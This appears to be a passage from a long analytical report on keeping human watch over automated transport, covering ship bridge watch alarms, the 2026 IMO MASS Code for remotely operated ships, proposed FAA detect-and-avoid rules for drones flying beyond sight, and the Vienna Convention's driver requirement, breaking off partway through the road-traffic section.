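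The system requires the officer on watch to respond at intervals. Under the IMO's 2002 performance standard, the master sets a period of between 3 and 12 minutes, after which a light flashes on the bridge. The officer cancels it, usually by pressing a button, and the period starts again. If nobody responds within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds it sounds in the cabin of the master or a back-up officer, and about 90 seconds later it sounds where other crew members can hear it and come to the bridge. The sequence resembles the one for an engine fault, but an officer's failure to respond triggers it.

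On the longest setting, the master's alarm sounds twelve and a half minutes after the officer's last response, by which time a ship making 15 knots has travelled about three nautical miles. A shorter setting reduces the delay but interrupts an alert officer more often.

Pressing the button shows that the officer is awake but not that he is looking out. To address this, the standard allows reset buttons only at positions on the bridge with a proper view, but an officer could still press one every few minutes while reading his phone. The alarm also does not scan the sea, so it cannot detect an approaching vessel. It replaces a second person only in checking that the officer is conscious and at his post.

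People can also switch off the watch alarm. The MCA's warning of 2000 mentions a chief mate who had received a 12-month prison sentence after his cargo ship ran aground, causing £100,000 of damage. He had been drunk on watch and had disabled the alarm, which some ships carried before it became compulsory. The later performance standard restricts the controls to the master, but this does not prevent the master from switching the alarm off.

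MAIB counted 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and similar accidents that it had completed since the mandate. In 20 of them, the officer had been alone on watch at night or in restricted visibility, someone had disabled the alarm, or both. These figures cannot be used to calculate how much more dangerous a solo watch is, because MAIB investigates accidents and its files do not count the ships that sailed the same way and arrived safely. The cases do show that some ships sail with a lone officer at night despite the rules. Supporters of new trials could argue that a supervised solo watch with good equipment would be better than this. Opponents could answer that crews who ignore today's rules would be no more careful with the conditions attached to a solo watch.

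### Why regulators accepted one change and refused the other

An approaching collision often leaves more time to react than an engine fault does. An engine explosion takes an instant, while two ships twelve miles apart and approaching head-on at 15 knots each have 24 minutes before they meet. A more useful difference is that machinery usually has a safe state that the equipment can reach by itself. Stopping a boiler or an overheating pump removes or at least contains the danger, but stopping a ship's engine near another vessel may make matters worse, since the ship keeps moving for a long way and becomes harder to steer. The right manoeuvre depends on what the other vessel is doing. This is a good reason not to leave the bridge empty, but it does not explain why one officer was not enough, since an officer alone on the bridge can still manoeuvre at once.

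A better explanation is that the dangers differ. In an engine room, designers can list most of what might go wrong, put a sensor on each item and set a limit in advance. The ship's owner also controls everything in the space. A look-out has to find things that nobody has listed, such as an unlit boat or a person in the water, and some of them will not show up on radar. The people at risk often have no connection to the ship. But an engine failure can also kill outsiders. When the container ship *Dali* lost power leaving Baltimore in March 2024, it hit a bridge and six road workers died.

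Keeping watch alone is harder in the dark, which fits the IMO's distinction between day and night. Officers may not take over a watch until their eyes have adjusted to the light conditions. A lone officer who turns to a bright screen or a chart loses some of that adjustment and stops looking out of the window in the meantime. The STCW standards also describe it as "highly dangerous", on a ship under automatic steering, to reach the point where an officer without assistance has to break off the look-out to take emergency action. An officer recovers quickly from a glance at the radar by day, but at night it helps that a second person keeps watching while the officer does other work. The usual bridge equipment of the 1990s could not do that. An infrared camera with good software might, and this is the best argument for repeating the trials.

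Saving labour was a motive in both cases, so it cannot easily explain the different results. Unattended engine rooms probably freed more working time than solo bridge watches would have, because they released whole engineering watches rather than one look-out. The Dutch shipowners' association, quoted by AJOT, says that dropping the night look-out would free a crew member for daytime work and reduce stress on everyone. That is plausible if the crew stays the same size, but an owner could instead sail with fewer people. Fear of this may have influenced some of the governments that opposed the trials. MarineLink mentions their pressure but not their reasons, and the IMO had accepted unattended engine rooms despite job losses.

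The two cases differ more clearly in the quality of their evidence. An engineer can test an alarm by simulating low oil pressure and seeing whether the cabin alarm goes off, and regulation 46 requires such tests routinely. Real faults are also frequent enough to show whether the system works, and by the time the IMO wrote part E, owners had been running ships with unattended engine rooms for well over a decade. Collisions are rare, so a trial on about thirty ships was unlikely to show whether a second person prevents them. Even if all thirty had sailed with a lone officer every night for five years without a collision, those 150 ship-years would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such ships have fewer than about one collision in every fifty ship-years. A look-out who prevented one collision in every few hundred ship-years would be well worth having, but the trial could not have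 detected that effect.

The administrations that reported equal safety may therefore have been right, but their results could not have shown it, and the majority had grounds for caution even if some also had other motives. A new trial could provide stronger evidence for a solo watch by measuring detection instead of accidents. With the full night watch still on the bridge, investigators could record when the camera system, the officer and the separate look-out each first detected every vessel the ship met. Thousands of encounters would show how often the look-out detected a vessel first, and whether the cameras missed the small, unlit boats that matter most.

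## Autonomous cargo ships under the 2026 MASS Code

In May 2026 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code (resolution MSC.595(111)), a set of rules for cargo ships that may have nobody on board. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO (2026) describes it as the product of nearly a decade of negotiation, legal work and trials at sea. The Code is not mandatory. Its provisions use "should" rather than "must" and bind a shipowner only if the flag state gives them effect.

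The Code covers cargo ships to which chapter I of SOLAS applies, broadly those of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, and the resolution invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, government ships on non-commercial service and passenger ships, although Morgan (2026) reports in *IMO Adopts MASS Code* that IMO will consider passenger ships as experience accumulates. Even for a cargo ship within this scope, the Code applies only where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

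The Code also applies function by function, so a fully crewed ship comes under it for navigation alone if software takes over the navigation. The preamble reserves the Code for autonomous or remote technology that augments or replaces work the crew on board would otherwise do, so better automation alone does not bring a ship within it. That line is hard to draw, because alarms in unattended engine rooms also replaced crew work, and SOLAS already covers them.

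IMO plans to draft a mandatory version of the Code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations found this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, and accepted that it might have to revisit that target.

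### What the 2021 review had found

Between 2017 and 2021, the IMO reviewed its treaties to see how far they could apply to autonomous ships. This "regulatory scoping exercise" used four degrees of autonomy, which Morgan summarises. In degree one, seafarers on board use automated decision support. In degree two, people elsewhere operate the ship, but seafarers stay on board. In degree three, people operate the ship remotely with no crew on board. In degree four, the ship's own systems determine what it does.

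For ships without a crew, the exercise found that IMO would have to clarify what "master", "crew" and "responsible person" mean. It left open whether a remote operator is a seafarer, and it found gaps in the provisions on watchkeeping, bridge alarms and search and rescue. It also concluded that IMO should amend COLREG for such ships.

Under the Code, the master must be a human being but may be ashore. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those under the STCW Convention, but the Code does not call them seafarers, and it lets flag states decide whether the STCW watchkeeping standards apply to their work.

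The MASS Code does not change the duty to keep a look-out, and the word "look-out" does not occur in its text. Paragraph 16.2 requires autonomous ships to comply with COLREG, and paragraph 8.1.1 gives them no privilege over conventional ships. IMO's published timetable includes a new SOLAS chapter but no amendment to COLREG, so the dispute over whether a camera can supply "sight and hearing" remains unresolved.

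The Code covers the substance of all four degrees of autonomy, as Morgan writes, but replaces them with "modes of operation" because one ship may work in several ways on a single voyage, such as navigating autonomously in mid-ocean and entering port under remote control. The record attached to a ship's certificate contains a grid for each phase of the voyage, showing who performs each function, who supervises it and where they are.

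### The four tasks in the text

Under paragraph 16.4.2 of IMO's Code, the navigation system should continuously monitor all the information necessary for safe navigation, analyse the situation and predict how it will develop. The system would therefore do the sensing and much of the appraising. The Code defines "situational awareness" as perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next, which is close to the "full appraisal" that Rule 5 requires of a look-out.

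Under paragraph 8.7.1 of the Code, crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and paragraph 10.7 requires software that lets them do so at any time. But an operator ashore who wants to check whether the system has missed a boat can consult only what the ship's own sensors send. The Code is stricter about fire, where the means of detection and confirmation should be independent of each other. Similarly, either an independent function or a human operator should be able to supervise the system that monitors the ship's stability. Chapter 16, on navigation, has no equivalent rule for monitoring the ship's surroundings, although the Code requires redundancy in general.

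In Baum and Laux's terms, chapter 16 makes the master a gate for the voyage plan and a switch for collision avoidance. Software may draft a voyage plan, but it cannot use or modify one without the master's approval. To avoid a collision, the system may alter course or speed by itself, and a person may override it. Under paragraph 16.5, the override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and immediate.

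The two arrangements can conflict. The system may leave the planned route only within predefined limits, and should alert the master when circumstances call for a larger deviation. If a crossing ferry leaves no room within those limits, the system must either break COLREG by failing to keep clear or exceed the limits without approval. COLREG presumably prevails, since the Code only supplements it. Designers can make the conflict rare by setting wide limits.

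Under paragraph 8.7.3 of the Code, a human master is responsible in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any given time (paragraph 14.2.1.14). This responsibility is operational. The Code does not determine civil or criminal liability, as Leite Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. But it requires software to be auditable and traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it, which should help investigators look beyond the master.

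### A watch kept from ashore

Paragraph 14.3 allows remote operators to keep a safe watch without being on board. This is hard to reconcile with the STCW rule that the officer in charge must be on the bridge or in a directly associated place. To resolve this, paragraph 14.1.3 lets the flag state treat the remote centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, even though the centre may be on another continent. A port state that reads STCW strictly might not accept this, because STCW is a treaty and the Code is voluntary.

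A master may be ashore only while nobody is on board, because paragraph 14.2.1.12 requires the master to be on the ship if there are "crew or persons on board". Taken literally, this covers a harbour pilot who boards for the last few miles, and also shipwrecked people the ship has just picked up. The drafters cannot have meant to include rescued people, because another chapter provides for them to communicate with the remote centre, but the rule has no exception for them or for pilots.

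### Three ships and a failing link

Suppose one remote centre runs three uncrewed cargo ships, A, B and C. One operator is on watch, and one master, also at the centre, is responsible for all three. At 02:10 ship A's navigation system raises an alert because avoiding a crossing ferry would take the ship outside the limits of its voyage plan. Seconds later, another alert shows that one of ship B's two radars has failed. At 02:12 the satellite link to ship A begins to fail.

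Much of the Code applies before the ships sail. The centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, and each ship needs its own document setting the minimum crew. A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping, which every flag state concerned must approve. Under the Code, for example, the authorities may need to review a centre's approval when it adds a second ship.

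The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator or per master, so one master could have three ships, although each ship may have only one master at a time. The owner must show that staffing is sufficient for normal operation, fallback and emergencies, given the workload that the division of tasks will place on each operator. Each flag state then decides for itself whether the owner has shown this. If the three ships fly different flags, all three states must approve the same watchkeeping plan, and the Code has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

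In the hours before 02:10, the operator has little to do. Paragraph 14.3 requires duties that "maintain operational attentiveness" but prescribes no method. The Code does not mention a watch alarm at the operator's desk like the one on a ship's bridge.

The alerts should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. The screen should sort them by ship, and the software should help prioritize them. The ferry is more urgent than a failed radar with a working spare. Under paragraph 13.4.2 the operator should be able to pass ship B's alerts to another desk, but the Code does not specifically require that desk to be staffed. It provides only that staffing should allow an effective response to emergencies and system failures. The master should receive both alerts.

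Two simultaneous emergencies would be more difficult. Under paragraph 13.4.3, when an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. One person cannot do this properly for two ships at once. The master could transfer ship B to a colleague, but the Code requires enough time for an incoming master to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship, and an emergency may not allow it. Although the Code does not state this explicitly, a flag state could reasonably conclude that a master may take on three ships only if a second master who already knows them is nearby.

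Other rules cover failures of the link. A single failure should not reduce the link's capacity. If capacity falls anyway, the more important data should be sent first, and the operator should be able to see the state of the link. When necessary, the ship should enter a "fallback state", a condition that the owner has defined, assessed for risk and had approved in advance.

The Code leaves the owner to propose the fallback state, which could be stopping, anchoring or continuing slowly. The fallback response should avoid harm to other ships, so if stopping would leave the ship in front of a ferry, the software would have to avoid the ferry first. The software should also notify the remote operators that the ship is entering fallback, which may be impossible if the communications link is broken.

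The Code also does not address what other ships should be told. Under COLREG, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as required because of an exceptional circumstance shows two red lights, one above the other. Ship A has lost its operator but can still steer, so these lights would probably mislead the ferry. COLREG has no signal that better fits the ship's condition.

While the link is down, software alone senses, appraises and intervenes, and the master remains responsible for the ship even though nobody ashore can reach it. Investigators can later ask for the logs, which the owner should keep for at least 30 days in enough detail to reconstruct both the automated decisions and the remote operation. If the ships collided, national law and the liability conventions would determine who pays.

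### Software as supervisor

Under paragraph 8.6.2, the owner must identify which agents, human or software, perform each function and which supervise it. The accompanying template allows supervision by "human and/or software", so one program could steer the ship while another checked its decisions.

Paragraph 8.7.2, by contrast, states that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", and that the crew or remote operators should therefore "always be able and prepared" to take over from the software, without risk to the outcome. Read literally, that last condition is impossible to meet, because every change of control carries some risk.

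The two provisions are compatible if software supervises from moment to moment and a person backs it up, but it is unclear how ready that person has to be. If being prepared means following the traffic around the ship continuously, the operator is doing a look-out's work at a screen, and the supervising software saves little labour. It could instead mean being on call, like the engineer responsible for an unattended engine room. Paragraph 8.7.4 supports this second reading because it requires "ample time and sufficient information" for the operator to establish situational awareness, and an operator who had been watching continuously would hardly need ample time. The immediate override in paragraph 16.5 does not settle the question. It ensures that the controls respond at once, but the person using them may still need several minutes to understand the situation.

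An on-call operator will often have those minutes at sea, where ships approach each other slowly by the standards of road or air traffic. The Code is also meant to ensure early notice, and its examples of alerts include one for when a critical system "is about to exceed" the conditions it was designed for. This works for difficulties that the software detects, such as worsening visibility or a loss of satellite coverage. But if the software misses a hazard, as it may with an unlit wooden boat, no alert goes out and the operator has no reason to look. The comparison with the engineer on call is therefore limited.

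A person could narrow this gap by regularly looking at the camera images, whether or not there was an alert. The Code permits this but does not require it. Paragraph 16.4.2 requires only a means of making the system's information and analysis accessible "as necessary". A flag state that wanted to preserve more of the traditional look-out could make such checks a condition of approval, though remote operation would then save less labour.

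### A master without the means to act

If ship A had struck the ferry while the link was down, its named master would have been unable to intervene. Leite Neves da Luz calls this risk a "capability gap", in which somebody holds the responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention needed to discharge it. It differs from the responsibility gap that writers on autonomous systems often worry about, where a machine causes harm and nobody is responsible.

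Leite Neves da Luz connects this with the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 94 requires each flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships and to ensure that each has a properly qualified master and officers in charge. He reads the article as not requiring the master to command from the bridge, so a master ashore who has real control can satisfy it. Article 98 requires states to make their masters help people in danger at sea. A master ashore can order the ship to the scene, but people or equipment must still get those in danger out of the water. The Code therefore requires a rescue plan specific to each ship, equipment that works without a crew, and safe accommodation for those rescued. The equipment requirement is demanding because an exhausted swimmer may have to use the equipment alone.

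The Code generally addresses the capability gap by making the means available to the master part of what the flag state approves. The master and operators should have accurate and timely information, time to absorb it, an independent override and a connection adequate for the intended operation. Under paragraph 14.2.2, remote operators should not receive any duty they cannot perform safely and effectively from the centre. The company's safety management system should also preserve the master's overriding authority. A master who cannot cope with three ships could presumably use that authority to order one to stop, but may hesitate as an employee in the company's own control room.

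These conditions address the objection directly, but they are hard to enforce because they use words such as "ample", "sufficient" and "timely" without giving figures. An inspector can establish that a bridge watch alarm fails its standard, which specifies minutes and seconds, but has no comparable measure for establishing that a remote master has too little time. Morgan defends the goal-based approach by arguing that the technology is changing so fast that a prescriptive code would be obsolete before it became mandatory. Leite Neves da Luz makes the more modest claim that the Code gives flag states a common framework for assessing whether remote command preserves the substance of their existing duties.

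Figures would still not solve the problem of a lost link, when the master is responsible "at all times" but cannot intervene. The responsibility then makes sense only for earlier decisions, such as sailing that route with that connection and that fallback state. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory involvement. But the Code gives the master only some of these decisions. The master approves the voyage plan, while the owner proposes the fallback states and the flag state accepts them. A fair allocation of responsibility would have to reflect who made each choice, and naming a single master does not do this by itself.

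### Testing the arrangement

IMO plans to learn how the Code works during an "experience-building phase". The committee established the phase in May 2026, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how it would operate, according to IMO's report of the session. Japan had already proposed a standard feedback form, South Korea a three-stage scheme like the one IMO used for its ballast water convention, and One Sea, an industry association, standardised data and strict deadlines. Japan was also running trials with four ships and two remote centres, about the scale at which one centre begins to watch several ships.

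The data participants record will matter more than the number of ships taking part. Accident-free voyages by a few ships would prove as little as they did in the night trials. Leite Neves da Luz wants the phase to cover transfers of command between centres, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships, software updates that change who does what, and attempts to override the system under time pressure. He argues that near misses and failed interventions may teach more than routine operation because they show when a master can no longer use their authority. Most of these situations can be staged, so investigators could measure how long a remote master takes to understand the situation and act, which would provide the figures the Code lacks.

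The committee has left the framework to its next session, MSC 112, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). The working group's draft terms of reference include the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository. Owners can already put ships into service under the Code, but they have no common way to report problems until the committee agrees on these items.

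## Drones and the pilot's duty to see and avoid other aircraft

The MASS Code requires "ample time" for a remote operator but gives no figure. Aviation engineers needed one, because a drone flying out of its operator's sight needs software that can detect when another aircraft is too close. Engineers in the United States had defined that threshold in feet and seconds by 2017, but the government is still deciding which aircraft must watch for others.

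### A duty that names a person

Section 91.113(b) of the US aviation regulations, in eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, requires "each person operating an aircraft" to be vigilant "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". This duty applies whenever the weather permits, even to pilots flying on instruments. A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless "well clear" of it, a phrase the section does not define.

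Rule 5 places the look-out duty on the vessel, but the aviation rule places it on a person. The aviation rule also covers the avoiding manoeuvre, so one operator has to sense, appraise and intervene. That operator need not be human, since the regulations elsewhere count companies as persons. But the word "see" suggests human eyesight, and the sentence on giving way puts that duty on "the pilot".

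The duty to see and avoid other aircraft still applies to a drone's operator, but it is unclear how the operator can comply. The operator may be in an office fifty miles away, and can watch a screen attentively without ever seeing the aeroplane that the drone is about to hit. This problem does not arise in an ordinary aeroplane, where the pilot sits behind the windscreen.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has required drone operators to provide an equivalent to a pilot's ability to see and avoid other aircraft. According to the FAA's *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022), by an advisory committee that included drone companies and pilots' groups, operators have usually relied on the remote pilot's eyes, observers on the ground, or observers in a chase plane who stay in constant contact with the pilot. All of these keep a person near the drone, which greatly increases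 the cost and limits where the drone can usefully go.

### Drones within sight

Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rule for small commercial drones, adopted this approach. Throughout the flight, the remote pilot must be able to see the drone well enough to check the airspace around it for other traffic, with no aid except glasses or contact lenses. A camera on the drone does not meet this requirement, however good the picture. The operator may use a visual observer to do the actual watching, but the pilot must still be able to see the drone, so using an observer does not allow it to fly farther away.

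Small drones must also give way to every other aircraft. In a passage the committee quotes, the FAA reasoned that pilots would struggle to see something so small, and that the difference in speed made this worse. It thought technology might one day solve the problem but was not yet ready.

An operator who wants to fly a drone beyond line of sight has to ask the FAA for a waiver for that operation. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes the line-of-sight rule as suitable for low-risk flights but a serious limitation after a disaster, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. The FAA has also gathered experience through a test programme called BEYOND. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports more than 70,000 flights in the first phase, including over 48,000 beyond sight. Such flights can test links and procedures, but like the solo night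 watches at sea, they are too few to show much about collision risk. Mid-air collisions are rare even among crewed aircraft flying visually, for which the committee estimated only one per 1.08 million flight hours.

### The proposed rule for flights beyond sight

The FAA published a proposed general rule for such flights, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, but the rule is not yet final. Congress gave the agency sixteen months from publication to finish, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. The FAA had already missed an earlier deadline of 1 February 2026, set by executive order, according to the trade news site DroneXL (2026). On 10 July 2026 the FAA sent a final text to the White House office that reviews regulations, but Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that its contents were not public. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*,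 reported that the review was still under way on 3 December. The final rule may therefore differ from the proposal.

Under the proposal, drones would generally fly at or below 400 feet and would automatically detect and avoid "cooperating" aircraft, meaning those that broadcast their position. Many aeroplanes already do this with a transmitter called ADS-B Out. The FAA would also accept smaller "electronic conspicuity" devices, once it had approved a type.

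A drone that relies on these signals can sense only aircraft that announce themselves. Finding the others takes something like radar, a camera or a microphone. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the public comments, explains that the proposal would require this ability only in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere the proposal would reverse the present rule, under which a small drone always gives way:

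| Where a drone meets a crewed aircraft | If the crewed aircraft broadcasts | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Class B or C airspace, or the most densely populated areas | Drone yields | Drone yields and must be able to detect it |
| Taking off or landing at an airport or heliport elsewhere | Drone yields | Drone yields, with no specific duty to be able to detect it |
| Most other places | Drone yields | Crewed aircraft yields |

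Under the middle row, a drone would have to yield to some aircraft that it might have no means of detecting. Operators could avoid much of this problem by routing drones away from airports, where the proposal already forbids them to interfere with traffic. The proposal also makes an exception for "shielded areas" close to structures. NAAA, which represents crop-spraying pilots, summarises this as lifting the drone's duty to yield there. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) reads it as giving the drone priority even over an aeroplane that is broadcasting its position.

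More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. In January 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period for fourteen days to ask, among other things, whether suitable portable devices already existed and whether they could warn a pilot when they stopped working.

The FAA's proposal keeps two human roles for operators that need a full certificate because of the size, weight or speed of their drones or the size of their fleets. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators directly oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. The FAA would decide case by case how many drones an operator could fly at once.

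According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), flight coordinators would issue high-level commands through the automated system rather than steer the aircraft. The firm also reports commenters' objection that this removes human intervention as a safety backstop. In Baum and Laux's terms, the coordinator is still a switch, but one with few options. The objection is strongest for operators whose skilled pilots now fly under waivers, because the proposal would end new waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight. It is weaker for encounters with an aeroplane that nobody on the ground can see, since even a pilot with full manual control would have to rely on the same sensors as the software.

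### "Well clear" in feet and seconds

A pilot decides by eye whether a gap is wide enough to count as well clear, and two experienced pilots may disagree. Software needs a boundary. RTCA, an American body in which industry and government write technical standards for aviation, supplied one in DO-365 (2017), its standard for detect-and-avoid systems on larger drones. In cruising flight, two aircraft are no longer well clear when all of these conditions hold at once:

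- Their altitudes differ by 450 feet (137 metres) or less.
- On their present courses and speeds they would pass within 4,000 feet (1,219 metres) of each other horizontally.
- A measure of the time left, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.

Modified tau is (r² − D²) ÷ (r × c), where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c is the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and D is 4,000 feet. The standard sets modified tau to zero once the horizontal distance is 4,000 feet or less.

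Suppose a drone flying at 80 knots and a light aeroplane flying at 120 knots approach each other head-on at the same altitude. They close at 200 knots, or about 338 feet per second. At 20,000 feet apart, modified tau is (400 million − 16 million) ÷ (20,000 × 338), or about 57 seconds, so they are still well clear. They stop being well clear when modified tau falls to 35 seconds, which happens about 13,040 feet apart, a little over two nautical miles, and some 39 seconds before they would collide.

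The drone has to act before that point. If it needs 30 seconds to confirm the aeroplane's track, choose a manoeuvre and turn far enough, its sensor must detect the aeroplane at about 23,200 feet (3.8 nautical miles). A flight coordinator supervising several drones could easily spend those 30 seconds working out which one raised the alert, so in practice the software has to avoid the aeroplane.

Subtracting D² matters when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. A drone gaining on an aeroplane at 10 knots covers about 590 feet in 35 seconds, so a simple countdown would not reach 35 seconds until the two were about 590 feet apart. Modified tau reaches 35 seconds at about 4,300 feet.

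If the aeroplane in the head-on example were 500 feet higher, the aircraft would remain well clear even as one passed directly over the other. This suits American air traffic, where cruising altitudes often separate aircraft by exactly 500 feet. The exact threshold is partly a convention, since an aeroplane 440 feet above a drone is hardly more dangerous than one 460 feet above it. The well-clear volume also varies with the setting. RTCA uses smaller distances near airports, and a standard for small drones from ASTM, another standards body, uses 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically with no time threshold.

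A numerical definition of "well clear" lets engineers test a detect-and-avoid system in thousands of simulated encounters and count the failures. Section 91.113 still does not define the term, and pilots under that section have to be vigilant and use judgement.

### How often pilots see other aircraft

In a flight test around 1990, John Andrews of MIT Lincoln Laboratory had another aircraft intercept pilots who were not expecting it. They spotted it in 36 of 64 encounters, or 56 per cent, at a median distance of about one nautical mile. At the 200 knots in the example above, covering that distance takes 18 seconds. The FAA has long advised pilots to allow about 12.5 seconds to recognise a threat, decide and manoeuvre, which leaves little margin.

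Pilots are much better at spotting other aircraft when something tells them where to look. Andrews estimated that one second of searching after an alert is as effective as about eight seconds without one. Citing his work, the FAA's committee gives an average sighting rate of about 70 per cent across alerted and unalerted encounters. If the two kinds were weighted equally, that average implies a rate above 80 per cent for alerted pilots. A machine did the first part of the sensing for these pilots, so their rate does not measure unaided sight.

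The committee then argued that a pilot in a typical cockpit can see only about a quarter of the surrounding airspace. It multiplied 70 per cent by 25 per cent, concluded that pilots detect and avoid about 17.5 per cent of intruders, and described this as the level of risk already accepted in private flying.

The 17.5 per cent figure is too low to serve as a benchmark. The multiplication treats a threat as equally likely from every direction, including directly above and below, but an aeroplane that flies faster than a drone will mostly meet it ahead. The committee's estimate of collision risk also assumes that see-and-avoid prevents about 70 per cent of the collisions that would otherwise happen, with no reduction for the cockpit's blind areas. The estimate rests on four collisions in forty years between aircraft on instrument flight plans and aircraft flying visually, in one class of airspace.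 Sparse traffic also explains much of that low number, but this is not evidence that pilots see little.

Drones are much harder to spot than aeroplanes. In an Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University test that the committee cites, participants in good visual conditions detected a small drone on 12 of 40 occasions. They noticed a moving drone 9 times out of 18 but a stationary one only 3 times out of 22, and said afterwards that the task was harder than they had expected. AOPA quotes a 2017 modelling study from the same university of aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The estimated chance of detection was far below 50 per cent in every case and well under 10 per cent for drones like those hobbyists use. The test sample was small and the 2017 figures come from a model, but both suggest that small drones are hard to see.

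### Whether the machine should have to do better

The committee wanted the FAA to base the performance required of detect-and-avoid equipment on what see-and-avoid already achieves. Section 91.113 requires vigilance, so a pilot who scans the sky properly and still misses another aircraft has not necessarily broken the law. A sensor cannot make an effort to be vigilant, so it can be judged only by its results. If the FAA requires near-perfect results, drone operators must meet a standard that no crewed aircraft meets, and useful flights may not take place.

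The complaint about unstated benchmarks is fair, but a drone that only matched a pilot's detection rate would not be as safe as a piloted aeroplane. Suppose two light aeroplanes converge and each pilot, without an alert, has a 56 per cent chance of seeing the other. If the chances are independent, both pilots miss in about 19 per cent of encounters. Now suppose a small drone replaces one aeroplane, and the remaining pilot spots it 10 per cent of the time. If the drone's detector matches a pilot at 56 per cent, both sides miss in about 40 per cent of encounters, roughly double. To get back to 19 per cent, the drone would have to detect the aeroplane nearly 80 per cent of the time, because the pilot can hardly see the drone.

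The committee's partial answer is that a collision with a drone will probably do less harm than one between two aeroplanes, and nobody is aboard the drone to be killed. That could justify a lower detection rate for a very light drone. The argument is weaker for the heaviest drones the proposal would allow, which weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) loaded, although pilots should also find these easier to see. An average can also hide errors that identical machines repeat. In October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones reportedly hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other. AOPA declined to guess at the cause, but the calculation above assumes independence, which may not hold for a fleet that runs one version of the software.

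AOPA replies that all airspace users share the duty to avoid one another, so drones should be able to detect every crewed aircraft in all airspace. It estimates that at least 17,000 American aircraft cannot carry ADS-B Out because they have no electrical system, and adds that the signals are unreliable at low altitude and that transmitters fail. AOPA also wants the drone industry to pay for detection. Other commenters told the FAA that equipment to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position would be prohibitively expensive and that its safety value was unproven. Many of them preferred low-cost portable transmitters for crewed aircraft. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out for crewed aircraft below 500 feet but rejected the idea because of the cost and burden.

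The two sides disagree mainly about who should pay and how far to trust a broadcast. On who should yield when an aeroplane is not broadcasting, the evidence favours AOPA. In most low-altitude airspace, the proposal would give the drone priority and make the crewed pilot responsible for avoiding a drone that the pilot will probably never see. The drone's equipment cannot perform the duty to avoid the aeroplane, but the pilot cannot perform that duty either, so transferring it would not solve the problem.

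## Driverless vehicles and the rule that every vehicle has a driver

American aviation law assumes that someone operates each aircraft. The main treaty on road traffic, the *Convention on Road Traffic* (Vienna, 1968), requires in Article 8 that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver". Most European countries are parties to it. The United States is not, but its vehicle standards also assumed a human driver.

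### The driver's duties

The Vienna Convention defines a driver as any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals on a road. Article 8 requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. Article 13 requires drivers to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and carry out any required manoeuvre. Since 2006, drivers have also had to minimise activities other than driving.

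These articles require a person who can intervene, but they do not specify where that person must be. An operator who steers a car over a video link might therefore count as its driver, although nobody in 1968 would have had this in mind.

Driver assistance caused the first difficulty. An automatic emergency brake acts without the driver asking it to, which is hard to reconcile with control "at all times". GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records that the car industry's international association, OICA, proposed new wording to deal with this. The amendment that followed, Article 8(5bis), took effect in March 2016. It deems systems that influence how a vehicle is driven compatible with the duties of control if they meet the international technical rules on vehicles or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

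Article 8(5bis) allowed a car to steer itself down a motorway if it met one of the two conditions, but did not remove the requirement that the car have a driver.

### How Article 34bis works

Eight governments, including France, Sweden and Russia, proposed a second deeming provision in *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), a paper for the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The provision became Article 34bis, which has been in force since July 2022. It treats the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with certain national and international rules.

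Suppose a driverless shuttle carries passengers around Strasbourg. A lawyer checking it against Article 34bis would have to work through several conditions:

- The shuttle needs an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that exercise "dynamic control" on a sustained basis. Dynamic control includes steering, braking, monitoring the road and responding to traffic. The system must therefore do the sensing, appraising and intervening. A lane-keeping aid that relies on a person to watch the road does not qualify.
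- The system must be in use at that moment. If a mechanic switches it off and drives the shuttle back to the depot, the mechanic is an ordinary driver with the ordinary duties.
- The system must comply with French technical regulations and any applicable international instrument on vehicles.
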